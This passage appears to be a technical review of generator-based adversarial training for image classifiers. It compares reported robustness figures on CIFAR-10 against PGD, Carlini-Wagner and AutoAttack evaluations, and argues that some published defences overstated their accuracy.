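Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, trained the classifier and generator together so that each kept adapting to the other. They compared three generators on CIFAR-10. One received only the image. Another also received the gradient of the classifier's loss, and the third did this twice, with a fresh gradient for the second step. The table compares the resulting classifiers with an earlier one trained with PGD:

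| Training attacks | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD, 20 steps | Training time per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.3% | 47.0% | 1,311 seconds |
| Generator that sees only the image | 94.5% | 0.01% | 294 seconds |
| Generator that also sees the gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 618 seconds |
| The same, in two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 805 seconds |

Training against the generator gave no protection when the generator did not receive the gradient as an input. The generator had to store all its information about the classifier in its own parameters while the classifier kept changing, and the classifier needed to resist only the perturbations that the generator was producing at the time. With the gradient, the generator received up-to-date information about each image and worked more like a per-input attack that had learned how to choose its steps. The two-step version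 reduced its classifier's accuracy to 52.7%, close to the 52.1% that PGD reached with 100 steps.

This suggests only that a generator of modest size can be useful for adversarial training if it can use information from the classifier about each input. Two-step training was also faster, taking about 60% as long as training with PGD.

### What stronger attacks reveal

In *Robustness-via-Synthesis*, Baytaş and Deb (2021) used a generator that turns random noise into a perturbation, without taking the image or the gradient as input. They added the perturbation to whatever image came next, and hoped this design would produce more varied attacks than PGD. They trained the generator to push the classifier's internal features for altered images away from those for ordinary images, and trained the classifier to keep the two close together.

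Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 94.2% accurate on unaltered images, compared with 87.3% for one trained with PGD. Its advantage under attack disappeared as the attacks grew stronger:

| Attack | Trained with the noise-based generator | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.0% | 62.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 69.0% | 49.7% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.5% | 45.9% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.6% | 45.3% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 100 steps | 27.5% | 46.5% |
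| AdvGAN | 72.4% | 85.0% |

Increasing PGD from 7 steps to 100 lowered the generator-trained classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the PGD-trained classifier's by 4. The generator-trained classifier also did worse against AdvGAN, another generator. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, however, it did better than the PGD-trained classifier under Carlini and Wagner's attack (38.3% against 22.9%).

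The limited robustness may not have come from the generator. When Baytaş and Deb left the generator in place but stopped training the classifier to keep the two sets of features close, the classifier's accuracy under 20 steps of PGD fell from 57.5% to 24.6%.

Changing an attack's loss function can expose a weakness that extra PGD steps would miss. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which almost vanishes when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives the right label a score of 20 and the only other label a score of 0. The gradient is proportional to the probability of the wrong label, which is about 0.000000002. Dividing both scores by 10 changes none of the classifier's decisions but raises that probability to 0.12. Carlini and Wagner's attack instead uses the difference between the scores, so its gradient does not vanish in this way.

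*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* combines four methods in a test called AutoAttack. Two are versions of APGD with different losses, one looks for the smallest damaging change, and one tries random changes without using gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. Of 49 classifiers with published defences, AutoAttack found lower accuracy than their designers had reported for all but one. These four are for CIFAR-10:

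| Training method | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| Generator of Jang and colleagues | 37.4% | 35.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |

Jang and colleagues' generator receives random noise as well as the image and its gradient. Their reported robustness figure was nearly right, so the defence did provide some robustness, but less than training with PGD. The classifier was also less accurate on unaltered images than the PGD-trained one (78.9% against 87.1%), so the generator may not be the only difference between the two classifiers.

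The bottom two rows give reason to doubt the best results for generators. Jiang and colleagues reported 73% to 81% accuracy under attack when they combined their generator with adversarial interpolation, which trains on images altered to resemble other images in the classifier's internal features. Adversarial interpolation as originally published lost almost half its reported accuracy under AutoAttack. Baytaş and Deb took their measure of distance between features from feature scattering, which lost 24 points under the same attack. Neither team tested its own classifiers with AutoAttack, so their reported accuracies may be much too high.
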